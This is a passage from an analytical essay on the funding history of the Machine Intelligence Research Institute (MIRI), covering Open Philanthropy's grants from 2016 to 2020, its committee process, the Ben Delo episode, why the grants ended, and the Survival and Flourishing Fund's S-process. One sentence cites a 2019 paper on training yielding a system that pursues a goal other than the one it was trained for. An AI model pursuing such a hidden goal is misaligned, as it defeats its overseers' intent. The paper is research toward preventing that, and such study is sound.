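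Shulman only needed the next evaluation to be better than a very critical one, so he could win while Open Philanthropy remained unconvinced. But the outcome did partly answer Lewis's main worry, the poor quality of MIRI's papers, because an eminent outsider had now admired one of its results. Lewis had thought quality was a bigger problem than the papers' doubtful relevance, since nobody knew which approach to AI safety would work and it seemed sensible to try several. He also distrusted MIRI's explanation that even experts would need long conversations to appreciate its work, which he said made it sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

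### Was one reviewer enough?

A few months after the 2017 grant, a philosopher of science publicly objected to how Open Philanthropy had made the decision. Open Philanthropy had published a long account of a $500,000 grant, then a very short one of a grant more than seven times as large. The main new evidence was one anonymous reviewer's opinion of a paper that no journal had published. When she asked for the criteria behind the grant, Open Philanthropy replied that its assessment rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. She thought a panel of experts should have judged the proposal, because a single reviewer can be biased or miss something important. She also suggested paying in stages, so that MIRI would have to show results before receiving the rest.

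Defenders of the grant answered that most of the reasons were already in the 2016 account, and the new one only had to describe what had changed. They also noted that the yearly amount had risen by a factor of 2.5, from $500,000 to $1.25M. The factor of seven came from comparing one year of funding with three. One defender doubted that the right experts existed for a panel, arguing that machine learning researchers can judge whether a method will work on current systems but are not necessarily good judges of what will matter for much more capable ones. Another commenter accepted Open Philanthropy's general approach but thought it had explained this grant too little.

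The critic was right that outsiders couldn't check the review. The discussion also mostly overlooked a selection problem. Open Philanthropy had already consulted four technical advisors and eight outside reviewers about MIRI's work, and a funder that keeps asking qualified people is likely to find an enthusiast eventually. One enthusiast found this way would be poor evidence that most experts would admire the research, but better evidence for Open Philanthropy's conclusion that it had some real chance of being very valuable.

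Dewey had thought MIRI was already about the right size. It expanded anyway, with Open Philanthropy's money and a great deal from other donors. Its 2017 winter fundraiser raised $2.5M.

### The retraining grant of 2018

According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, MIRI received $150,000 in June 2018 to provide stipends and guidance to programmers and other technical people who were thinking of moving into AI safety. The project had little to do with agent foundations. Open Philanthropy said MIRI believed that stipends would make it easier for these people to leave their jobs, and that each would need three to six months.

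Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, chose the recipients. MIRI had made two awards by that September (MIRI, 2018), and Shlegeris later gave the number as three. He had met all three people while recruiting for MIRI. Two had finished by the time he gave that number, and both had reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One got a job in AI safety, and the other went into data science and hoped to work on safety later. Three is a small number of recipients for $150,000, but Shlegeris's account doesn't include the size of each stipend or how much of the grant was left.

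Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2016 and 2017 grants for Open Philanthropy, also recommended a $489,000 grant to MIRI in 2018 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools smaller donors' money. The grant was mainly meant to make MIRI more efficient and its staff more productive. It doesn't count towards Open Philanthropy's total.

### The committee

In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it decided what to give MIRI and several other large recipients in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the best ways to do good. Until then, one staff member had investigated each grant and recommended an amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the replacement, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organisations well.

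The members read the organisations' submissions and met to discuss topics such as how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of holding some back for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' allocations to set the grant amounts. It chose averaging over majority votes or consensus so that individual judgement would still count.

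Averaging votes rather than following the majority can make a large difference to an organisation that people disagree about. Suppose four of five voting members would give MIRI $1M and the fifth would give it $9M. A majority would settle on $1M, but the average is $2.6M, so one enthusiast can more than double the grant without persuading anybody. Open Philanthropy's accounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants don't include the votes, so it isn't known whether this happened with MIRI.

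The committee also made a broader comparison than Open Philanthropy's advisors had made in 2016. The advisors had compared agent foundations with other technical research on AI safety, whereas committee members were dividing money among organisations in effective altruism, and each vote covered everything an organisation did. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships among MIRI's planned activities, alongside research. A member could consider the mathematics unlikely to succeed and still value MIRI for bringing talented people into the field. The amounts also depended on the size of the budget, so a member who always gave MIRI the same share would give it more money whenever the budget grew.

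Open Philanthropy said it was trying this because it found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get as they grew, and because it didn't think it understood them well enough to hold them to account, given how much of their money it provided. It also said that individual donors sometimes seemed to believe it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. Donors who took the later grants to MIRI as an expert verdict on its research were making this mistake.

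In its first round, the committee gave MIRI $2,112,500 over two years, on top of the money still due from 2017. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November, raising the new grant to $2,652,500. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw "the basic pros and cons" much as it had in its earlier accounts, and did not elaborate. It repeated that sentence almost word for word for the 2020 grant. The committee continued until February 2022, when two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams replaced it.

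### Growth without published results

MIRI's spending rose from $2.1M in 2017 to $3.5M in 2018. MIRI (2018) expected to spend between $4.4M and $5.5M in 2019, but it spent about $6M. Most of the increase came from hiring, but MIRI had also raised the pay of staff who had been accepting low salaries, and in 2018 it ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists who might work on AI risk. By the end of 2019 it had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was about to bring the research team to 20.

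The research became harder to judge over the same period. In 2018 MIRI announced new research directions that it had been developing alongside agent foundations, and it adopted a policy of keeping the results private by default. MIRI (2019) reported slower progress that year than expected. Soares felt steadily less confused about the problems but was disappointed not to have more exciting results.

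The committee had some public work to consider. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper, examined how training could produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for. The paper was about machine learning, so the advisors' main objection to agent foundations did not apply to it, and MIRI was very happy with the research it prompted elsewhere. The Journal of Philosophy accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein, which suggested that philosophers were starting to take up ideas they had mostly ignored. Open Philanthropy didn't mention either paper in its account of the 2020 grant.

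Neither of the committee's grants came with a published statement that MIRI had met the conditions Open Philanthropy set in 2016 for funding it beyond two years.

Smaller donors gave MIRI less in its 2019 fundraiser than the year before. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported donations of $601,120, down from $947,000, against a goal of $1M. Several donors had said they disagreed with the secrecy or couldn't evaluate MIRI without more published research. MIRI also suggested other explanations, including a lower price for the cryptocurrency ether, changes to American tax law, and chance, since a few large gifts usually decided how well a fundraiser did. Two months after the fundraiser ended, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI.

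### The 2020 grant and Ben Delo

The February 2020 grant was for $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI was also due about $1.06M in 2020 from the second half of the 2019 grant, which brought the total for 2020 and 2021 to about $8.76M, or $4.38M a year. MIRI put this at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets, so they must have averaged about $7.3M a year.

The table compares MIRI's spending with what Open Philanthropy paid it. The 2019 figure combines $1.25M from the 2017 grant, $1.06M from the 2019 grant and the $540,000 added in November, which Open Philanthropy probably paid immediately.

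| Period | MIRI's spending | Open Philanthropy's payments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.5M | $1.4M | 40% |
| 2019 | about $6M | about $2.85M | 47% |
| 2020–2021, yearly average | about $7.3M (forecast) | $4.38M | 60% |

Open Philanthropy's payments roughly doubled from 2018 to 2019, and more than half of the increase in MIRI's spending came after the committee took over. If Open Philanthropy had kept covering 40% of MIRI's budget, budget growth alone would have raised its payments from $1.4M to about $2.9M a year by 2020. The other $1.5M or so of the increase came from its decision to cover a larger share.

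The 60% share was more than the half that the rule allowed, but Open Philanthropy expected part of it to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, rather than from its usual donors. In *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Karnofsky (2019) had announced that Delo would provide about $5M a year at first for Open Philanthropy to give to work on the long-term future. Delo was to supply $1.46M of MIRI's grant, or $730,000 a year. Without his share, the payments would have come to $3.65M a year, almost exactly half of $7.3M. Neither organisation gave this as the reason for the split, but it is what the rule would have required if Delo counted as a separate donor.

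The money from Delo never arrived. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Operations update on donations* (2020) records that news of American charges against BitMEX and Delo broke on 1 October 2020. *The British crypto billionaire funding free speech battles against the police* (Titcomb, 2025) reports that the charges were for breaking anti-money-laundering laws, and that Delo pleaded guilty and paid a $10M fine. Open Philanthropy cancelled the partnership. Karnofsky's updated announcement states that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for all the grants Delo was going to help fund. MIRI received the full amount, but Moskovitz and Tuna were now providing about 60% of its expected budget.

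The episode also left a discrepancy in the public figures. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* still gives the grant as $6,243,750, which is the full grant minus Delo's planned share. The five awards from 2016 to 2020 add up to about $13.3M with that figure and $14,756,250 with the full grant. The second total is within $2,000 of what MIRI credited to Open Philanthropy in November 2021.

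## Why was there no further grant after 2020?

Neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy has publicly explained why the grants ended. The dates suggest that MIRI didn't need another grant when the last one ran out. It had recently received two very large gifts, and it was cutting back the research that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for. Good Ventures later became more cautious about what it funded. That change came too late to explain why MIRI got no new grant when the last one ran out, but it may help explain why none followed.

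### When the money ran out

Open Philanthropy made its last award for MIRI's own work in February 2020, and the money covered 2020 and 2021. A renewal would have been due around the start of 2022, so nothing that happened in 2023 or later can have caused the lapse in funding.

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy's page on the 2017 grant listed the 2019 and 2020 grants as related items and nothing later. The list may be incomplete, but MIRI also says it last received major support in 2020 and 2021.

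The lifetime total that MIRI credits to Open Philanthropy rose by nearly $1.2M after November 2021. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had fairly recently funded AI Impacts. This makes it more likely that the increase was for AI Impacts, which MIRI hosted. If so, Open Philanthropy still sent money through MIRI's accounts after it had stopped paying for MIRI's own work.

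| Time | MIRI | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 and 2021 | Starts cutting back its research; receives about $20M in two gifts | The 2020 grant is still paying for part of MIRI's budget |
| Early 2022 | Is still reconsidering its strategy | The committee that set MIRI's grants closes, and no renewal follows |
| 2023 | Starts turning to policy and public communication | Good Ventures becomes more cautious in 2023 or early 2024, according to Habryka |
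| 2024 | Drops a planned fundraiser because it has $16M | Good Ventures withdraws from several areas |
| Late 2025 | Holds its first fundraiser since 2019 | Good Ventures reopens some of those areas |

### What the two organisations have said

MIRI (2024) came closest to an explanation in its end-of-year update. It said it had not needed to raise more money for some time, because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and because it had scaled back its research while it reconsidered its strategy. In its next appeal, MIRI (2025) again gave that support as the reason it had gone six years without a fundraiser.

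Both statements are about fundraising in general. A charity can apply to a foundation without holding a public fundraiser, so the statements don't show whether MIRI asked Open Philanthropy for a renewal. If it did, neither organization has disclosed the answer.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, later ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy. Around the end of 2024 he wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy turned people down were wrong. He said it often declined good projects because another funder suited them better or because its staff had other priorities that quarter. He was writing about applicants in general, not about MIRI. His warning deserves to be taken seriously, but he was defending his employer and gave outsiders no way to check any particular case.

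### Did MIRI need the money in 2022?

The larger of the two gifts in 2021 came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it was worth about $15.6M, with $2.5M for each of the next four years and the rest for 2025. MIRI's spending fell from $7.7M in 2020 to $5.4M in 2022. If Open Philanthropy had still aimed to cover half of the budget, it would have paid about $2.7M in 2022, slightly more than the $2.5M this gift provided that year.

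MIRI also had a good deal of other money. It spent at least $16M from 2022 to 2024 and expected to have $16M left at the end. Its funds at the start of 2022, plus any later donations and investment gains, therefore totaled at least $32M. Even if a third of that arrived after 2021, MIRI would have begun 2022 with enough for about four years' spending, twice its usual target.

A funder had little reason to add to this. The committee that set the 2019 and 2020 grants had discussed how much more money each organisation could use. In a comment collected in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser mentioned the same consideration when he said Open Philanthropy might again fund the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation.

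MIRI's reserves are a good reason for the lack of a grant in 2022 and 2023, but they can't explain it in late 2025. In December 2024 MIRI still had just over two years of reserves, partly because its investments had done well. But it asked supporters to donate or express interest, because it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its research in 2019 would also pay for policy and communications work. A year later it was $6M short of its target and was openly looking for money.

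### The doubts and the failed research

Open Philanthropy had had doubts about MIRI's research since 2016, but it still increased its support from $500,000 a year to more than $4M. Those doubts can't explain the end of the grants by themselves, so something else must have changed.

One change was in MIRI's research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had justified a larger grant partly by the small chance that MIRI's work would turn out to be extremely valuable. That justification was weaker after MIRI started scaling back in late 2020, when its main research programme was failing. An employee later said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI did not start turning to policy and public communication until 2023, so a renewal in early 2022 would have supported an organisation that had given up much of its old plan and did not yet have a new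 one.

Two grantmaking teams replaced Open Philanthropy's committee in February 2022, just when a renewal of MIRI's grant would have been due. MIRI therefore lost any advantage it had gained from the averaging of votes. The teams were also small. The employee in charge of technical AI safety grants later wrote that nobody else at Open Philanthropy worked mainly on funding technical research, and that its AI teams couldn't evaluate every plausible grant. The timing is the only evidence that the change affected MIRI.

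These explanations are compatible. An organisation with enough money for several years and no settled plan may not apply for a large grant, and a funder that doubts its research is unlikely to offer one unasked.

### Yudkowsky's post on Open Philanthropy's beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a broader complaint about how Open Philanthropy chose what to fund. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had expected advanced AI too late and underestimated the chance that it would be catastrophic. He believed that these views had controlled funding and that their supporters had promoted them publicly at the expense of saner ones. He had been saying this in private and felt guilty that nobody had been able to answer it, so he asked readers to prove him wrong before he wrote a longer critique.

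His main example was a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. As he remembered it, most of the leaders who disagreed with Cotra expected an even later date.

People with inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy disputed this in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One wrote that many staff had expected advanced AI within 30 years and put the risk of disaster above 10%. They thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios, partly because staff thought they could do more to help in them. Another had helped build the model behind a later Open Philanthropy report, which suggested that AI might advance much faster. This commenter said the basic argument was in place by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

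A third commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisors on AI or worked with closely. The speakers wanted to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early, but they insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to build, rather than dangerous. If this account is accurate, Yudkowsky could have been right about the views Open Philanthropy promoted but wrong about what many of its staff believed.

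Another commenter pointed out that a group of forecasters with strong records on other subjects had been much further off than Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report had predicted that somebody would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system by 2025, while in 2022 these forecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and suggested that Open Philanthropy might have led the forecasters to think it wanted to hear that AI was further away or less dangerous. He pointed to a contest it had held, with prizes for criticism of its views on AI, and said all the money had gone to entries that argued in that direction.

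The disagreement about timing is a poor explanation for the end of MIRI's grants, even though progress since 2020 has made Cotra's estimate of 2050 look too late. That estimate dates from 2020, the year of Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI. Expecting AI to arrive late was also a reason to fund agent foundations, which the 2016 advisors had thought especially unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded soon. If beliefs about timing played any part in 2022, it was more likely because staff had come to expect advanced AI sooner and so saw less time for MIRI's mathematics to become useful.

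The disagreement matters more for MIRI's work since 2023, which depends on convincing people that the danger is extreme and urgent. But not all of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with MIRI about this. Muehlhauser wrote that, by his own analysis since 2010, superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill everyone or leave them with very little power, though he was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone could be about technology that nobody yet understood.

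Muehlhauser also wanted people who agreed with Yudkowsky to argue their case "loudly and repeatedly", because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he thought most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the government institutes that test AI systems, had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A grantmaker with these views could admire MIRI's work and still prefer to fund something else.

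Muehlhauser similarly wrote that because Open Philanthropy was so uncertain about the risks, most of its AI funding went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, not to advocating specific interventions. MIRI was by then advocating one, an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Muehlhauser was not writing about MIRI, and he added that some grantees did campaign for policies that nearly all the leading AI companies opposed. Still, this preference is a plausible reason, unrelated to reputation, for Open Philanthropy to pass over MIRI's new work.

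### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of smaller areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near term. It didn't publish a full list. One commenter named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, the moral status of digital minds, and gene editing. Habryka reported that Lightcone and several programmes connected with the rationality community had also lost funding. This community, which formed largely around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, tries to improve how people reason and is closely tied to MIRI.

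Dustin Moskovitz answered critics at length in the online discussion. Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) notes that he has since deleted his account. His comments now appear as anonymous, but the replies still address him by name. He said that every area Good Ventures funded took some of his attention and energy as well as money. He had less attention and energy to spare than he once thought, and wanted to use them on causes he felt sure about. For example, he had considered insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced it deserved support ahead of chickens, cows or pigs.

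He had also deferred to Open Philanthropy's staff on these choices for years, but had disagreed with the results too often to keep trusting their judgement by default. He felt responsible for what recipients did with his money, "reputationally or otherwise", and couldn't get to know them all. He objected to what he saw as the rationality community's readiness to welcome people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about something unpopular. He wrote that he didn't want to be responsible for that community any more, even if funding it seemed to do more good than harm.

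Habryka replied that this amounted to a blacklist. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had confirmed that an organisation doing more than a little work in an excluded area could lose funding for all its other work. Moskovitz accepted that the cuts were broad. He said he had first tried to be more selective, but couldn't predict from his impression of an applicant which grants he would later regret.

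Habryka also argued that support for organisations like MIRI had helped to attract Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb as donors, and that the cuts would deter similar donors. Moskovitz doubted that their giving had depended on Open Philanthropy. In Tallinn's case, the timing is evidence for Moskovitz's view, because Tallinn was already supporting MIRI in 2010, six years before Open Philanthropy's first grant to it.

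The decision to withdraw came in 2024, so it can't have prevented a renewal two years earlier. It may still have affected MIRI, since Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, was the best-known writer in the community that Moskovitz no longer wanted to be responsible for. But Good Ventures didn't name MIRI, and Moskovitz said that AI safety deserved more of his attention.

### Habryka's claims and the replies

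Later in 2024, Habryka wrote that "MIRI could not get OP funding". He said the same of Lightcone, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and several other organisations. In his view, Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might say something controversial, become its political opponent or strain Moskovitz's other relationships. He thought it never stated these conditions but gave less and less to people who did not pick up on them.

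He first warned that he was speculating about "somewhat deceptive PR optimization" and was more likely than usual to be wrong, although he was quite confident of the broad trends. His claim about MIRI was one item in a list, and he didn't describe an application or a refusal. He later added that by "unable to get funding" he meant funding for the work people considered most important. He knew many recipients and staff members, so he was better informed than most outsiders. But he also had a grievance, because Open Philanthropy had refused to fund any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong.

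One person replied to Habryka by objecting that Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute nearly £15M in 2017 and 2018. Another answered that Habryka was writing about what Open Philanthropy would fund in 2024, not about its past. His remark about MIRI has to be read the same way. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone he had in mind, directly or indirectly, as recently as 2022. By his own account, then, the new caution came after MIRI's last grant had run out.

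Habryka wrote that he couldn't think of anyone who had helped create the field of AI safety and could still get Open Philanthropy's money. An AI safety researcher called this "just obviously false", saying that many of those people had jobs at AI companies or in government and didn't need grants. Someone else suggested that Open Philanthropy funded little technical safety research of any kind. Habryka answered that it was still by far the largest funder in the field and spent about $50M a year on such research.

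One commenter who shared many of Habryka's concerns said Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. The commenter did not name the projects and thought the problem had become less severe. They expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the people involved were too inexperienced and could do harm. If the commenter was right, a funder with that attitude would have been wary of MIRI's plan to tell governments bluntly that the race to superintelligence had to stop.

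In a podcast interview published by the blog Aceso Under Glass in April 2025, Habryka dated the change more clearly, to between mid-2023 and early 2024, when he believed Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation. He said projects then had to be obviously safe for that reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

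In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly called this kind of account an oversimplification. The listener thought he was also worried about funding things that might be harmful, and found it draining to be responsible for work he had no time to examine. A reader of the original discussion thought that Moskovitz had disputed some details but confirmed the main outline. Moskovitz's own comments suggest that he had several motives. He wrote about reputation, but also about limited attention, lack of conviction and his loss of trust in Open Philanthropy's judgement.

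Open Philanthropy's ability to help MIRI didn't depend entirely on Good Ventures' preferences either. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors on catastrophic risks, and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them in the previous year. Some of that went to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. Habryka thought these donors were a poor substitute, because he estimated that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for his own team, whose field included the kind of policy work MIRI was taking up.

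### The change in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures was also open, case by case, to more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy didn't expect this to make a big difference in practice, since it was increasingly working with other donors. The announcement did not mention the rationality community or MIRI.

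A few months later, in early 2026, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10M. MIRI thanked him by name, so it is hard to believe that he still considered an association with it too damaging. He may have thought so earlier and changed his mind, or he may have been more comfortable with a gift he had chosen himself than with one of many grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to him. MIRI did not say in its announcement why he gave the money then or why Open Philanthropy's grants had stopped.

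## How much did Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give?

Between 2020 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $2.54M for MIRI's own work, nearly all of it from Jaan Tallinn. That total is slightly less than Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant alone. Almost two-thirds of the SFF money was a single matching pledge in 2025. From 2021 to 2024, when Open Philanthropy's last grant ran out, SFF recommended only $54,000 for MIRI.

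### How SFF began

Andrew Critch, the founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), set up SFF in 2019 with roughly $2M of Tallinn's money passed on by BERI. He also helped develop SFF's method of choosing grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because it helps donors decide where to give. At first it made grants from its own donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity whose holder recommends how to spend the money. From 2020 Tallinn paid for most of the grants, and other donors such as Jed McCaleb gave smaller amounts. A grant "from SFF" is therefore usually a gift from Tallinn that SFF's evaluators recommended.

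SFF distributed about $5.4M across its two rounds in 2020, and expected to distribute $63.6M from its main round in 2026. In 2024 it also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications.

### How the S-process works

SFF's method of computing grants is the S-process, short for "simulation process". It has changed in detail over the years, but the main steps are these:

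1. Tallinn chooses a group of evaluators. There were six in the second round of 2021 and twelve in both 2024 and 2025.
2. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. In 2021 evaluators did this by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would become useless, and the shape of the curve between those two points.
3. The evaluators meet to discuss the applicants they disagree about, and revise their curves.
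4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. Software shares out the budget in small amounts, which were $1,000 each in 2021. Each $1,000 goes to the evaluator whose next dollar Tallinn values most, and from there to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. The value of the next dollar then falls for both, and the software repeats the step until the money runs out.
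6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Only the relative values within an evaluator's curves affect where that evaluator directs money. Multiplying every value by ten would not change the result, so evaluators can't gain influence by writing bigger numbers.

Here is an invented example. A funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so each directs $150,000. An institute and a laboratory have applied. Ana values the institute's first dollar at 10 and the laboratory's at 4. Ben values the institute's at 0 and the laboratory's at 10. All these values fall in a straight line and reach zero at $300,000, so the next dollar for an organisation that already has *x* dollars is worth:

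first-dollar value × (1 − *x* / 300,000)

All of Ana's $150,000 goes to the institute. Even after the institute has that money, she values its next dollar at 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5, which is more than the value of 4 she puts on the laboratory's first dollar. All of Ben's money goes to the laboratory.

Now suppose a third evaluator, Carl, joins and agrees with Ben. Each evaluator directs $100,000, and Ana still sends all of hers to the institute. The institute gets $100,000 even though two of the three evaluators would have given it nothing and a majority vote would have rejected it.

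Averaging their opinions would also have hurt the institute. On average, the three evaluators value the institute's first dollar at about 3.3 and the laboratory's at 8. Someone with those average opinions and $100,000 to give would send all of it to the laboratory, because even after that the laboratory's next dollar would be worth 5.3, more than the institute's first.

SFF intends this. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system generally favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. Open Philanthropy's committee also gave extra weight to enthusiasts by averaging its members' allocations.

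One of the 2021 evaluators complained afterwards that the method hardly distinguishes between an applicant the other evaluators find unimpressive and one they consider harmful. The others can only try to talk the evaluator who favors the grant out of it. Evaluators in that round could keep a grant off the public list, but they gave up that power because they wanted the results to be open and did not want their silence to count as approval. In later rounds, SFF marked a grant with one asterisk for each evaluator who wanted to reject it publicly.

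This system ought to favour an unusual organisation like MIRI. To be funded, MIRI needs one evaluator who ranks it near the top and whom Tallinn trusts with enough money, and it does not have to persuade a committee that its work is sound.

### The grants for MIRI's own work

The table combines the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list with the total for each round. Most of these totals come from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

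| Round | Grants to MIRI | Whole round | MIRI's share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | $340,000 | $1.8M | 19% |
| Second half of 2020 | $543,000 | $3.6M | 15% |
| 2021–2023, six rounds | none | $79.7M | 0% |
| 2024 | $54,000 | $19.9M | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $1,607,000 (matching pledge) | $34.9M | 4.6% |
| 2026, main round | none | $63.6M | 0% |
| **Total** | **$2,544,000** | | |

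In the first round of 2020, Tallinn gave $280,000, McCaleb $40,000 and SFF's own fund $20,000. Tallinn gave all the money after that, so his share of the total is $2,484,000.

MIRI was one of SFF's main recipients in 2020. Only LessWrong received more in the first round, and only the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, received more in the second. MIRI then received nothing from SFF from 2021 to 2023, while SFF's rounds became several times larger. If MIRI had kept even a 15% share, it would have received about $12M over those years.

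As of 21 November, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had listed no grant for MIRI's own work from any 2026 round. The *ai safety funder bulletin* gave September to November as the period for announcing the year's results. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, according to SFF, and Moskovitz had given MIRI $10M early that year, so MIRI may not have applied. SFF also opened three smaller rounds in 2026, with $2M to $4M each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, none of which is close to MIRI's work.

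### Who wanted to fund MIRI in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 SFF began dividing its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two specialised tracks, Freedom and Fairness, of three each. All three tracks could fund any applicant that qualified for evaluation. SFF also added a simulated evaluator, whose curves were the average of the other evaluators' curves, and gave it some money to direct. The published results therefore show where MIRI's support came from.

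| Source of the recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $0 | $46,000 |
| Freedom Track | $54,000 | $1,561,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Simulated average evaluator | $0 | $0 |

In both years MIRI depended almost entirely on the three Freedom Track evaluators. Two of them, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, let SFF publish their names each year, and the third stayed anonymous. The totals don't show whether one evaluator was responsible for most of the money or all three wanted to fund MIRI.

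The Main Track recommended $11.8M in 2024, and none of it was for MIRI. Its evaluators included the writer Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The average evaluator's zero means that the group as a whole preferred other applicants. But neither of MIRI's grants has an asterisk, so no evaluator chose to reject one publicly. Most of them seem to have considered MIRI a low priority, but not to have wanted to keep others from funding it.

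SFF's full evaluation for the 2024 grant added only $14,000 in new money. SFF had already awarded MIRI $40,000 as a "speculation grant", an advance that it later deducts from the final amount.

The 2025 pledge was almost 30 times as large. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), it was the third-largest recommendation of the round, after those for the AI Futures Project and the AI Policy Institute. Part of the increase came from the Freedom Track's larger budget. SFF had expected its evaluators to recommend $2M to $4M, but they recommended $14M, up from $3.3M the year before. If MIRI had received the same share of the track's money as in 2024, it would have got about $230,000, so the larger budget doesn't explain the other $1.3M or so.

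Matching probably explains part of the increase. SFF introduced matching pledges that year, and its software raised the evaluations of applicants who agreed to take their money this way, because each pledged dollar would also bring in money from other donors. Applicants could choose a rate from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for every dollar they raised. MIRI chose one for one, with a deadline of 31 December 2025, and its pledge was the largest of the round. MIRI also had less money in reserve than a year earlier and an established plan for its new work, which may also have contributed. SFF did not publish the evaluators' reasons, so the effect of each factor is unknown.

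SFF recorded the pledge in two slightly different ways. The announcement lists a $215,000 speculation grant and a $1,392,000 matching pledge, while the full list marks the whole $1,607,000 as a match. SFF also said in the announcement that it had made some speculation grants conditional on matching, and MIRI's was probably one of them. MIRI later reported a $1.6M match, which agrees with the full list.

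Two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, worked for MIRI, an apparent conflict of interest, though the track provided only 3% of MIRI's pledge. Under SFF's 2021 rules, evaluators with a conflict could not discuss the applicant concerned or fund it. If those rules still applied, only the other four evaluators could have directed money to MIRI, so the presence of Bourgon and Soares may have reduced the track's support for it. That doesn't explain why the track gave MIRI nothing in 2024, when neither was among the evaluators SFF named, although three of the six Main Track evaluators that year were anonymous.

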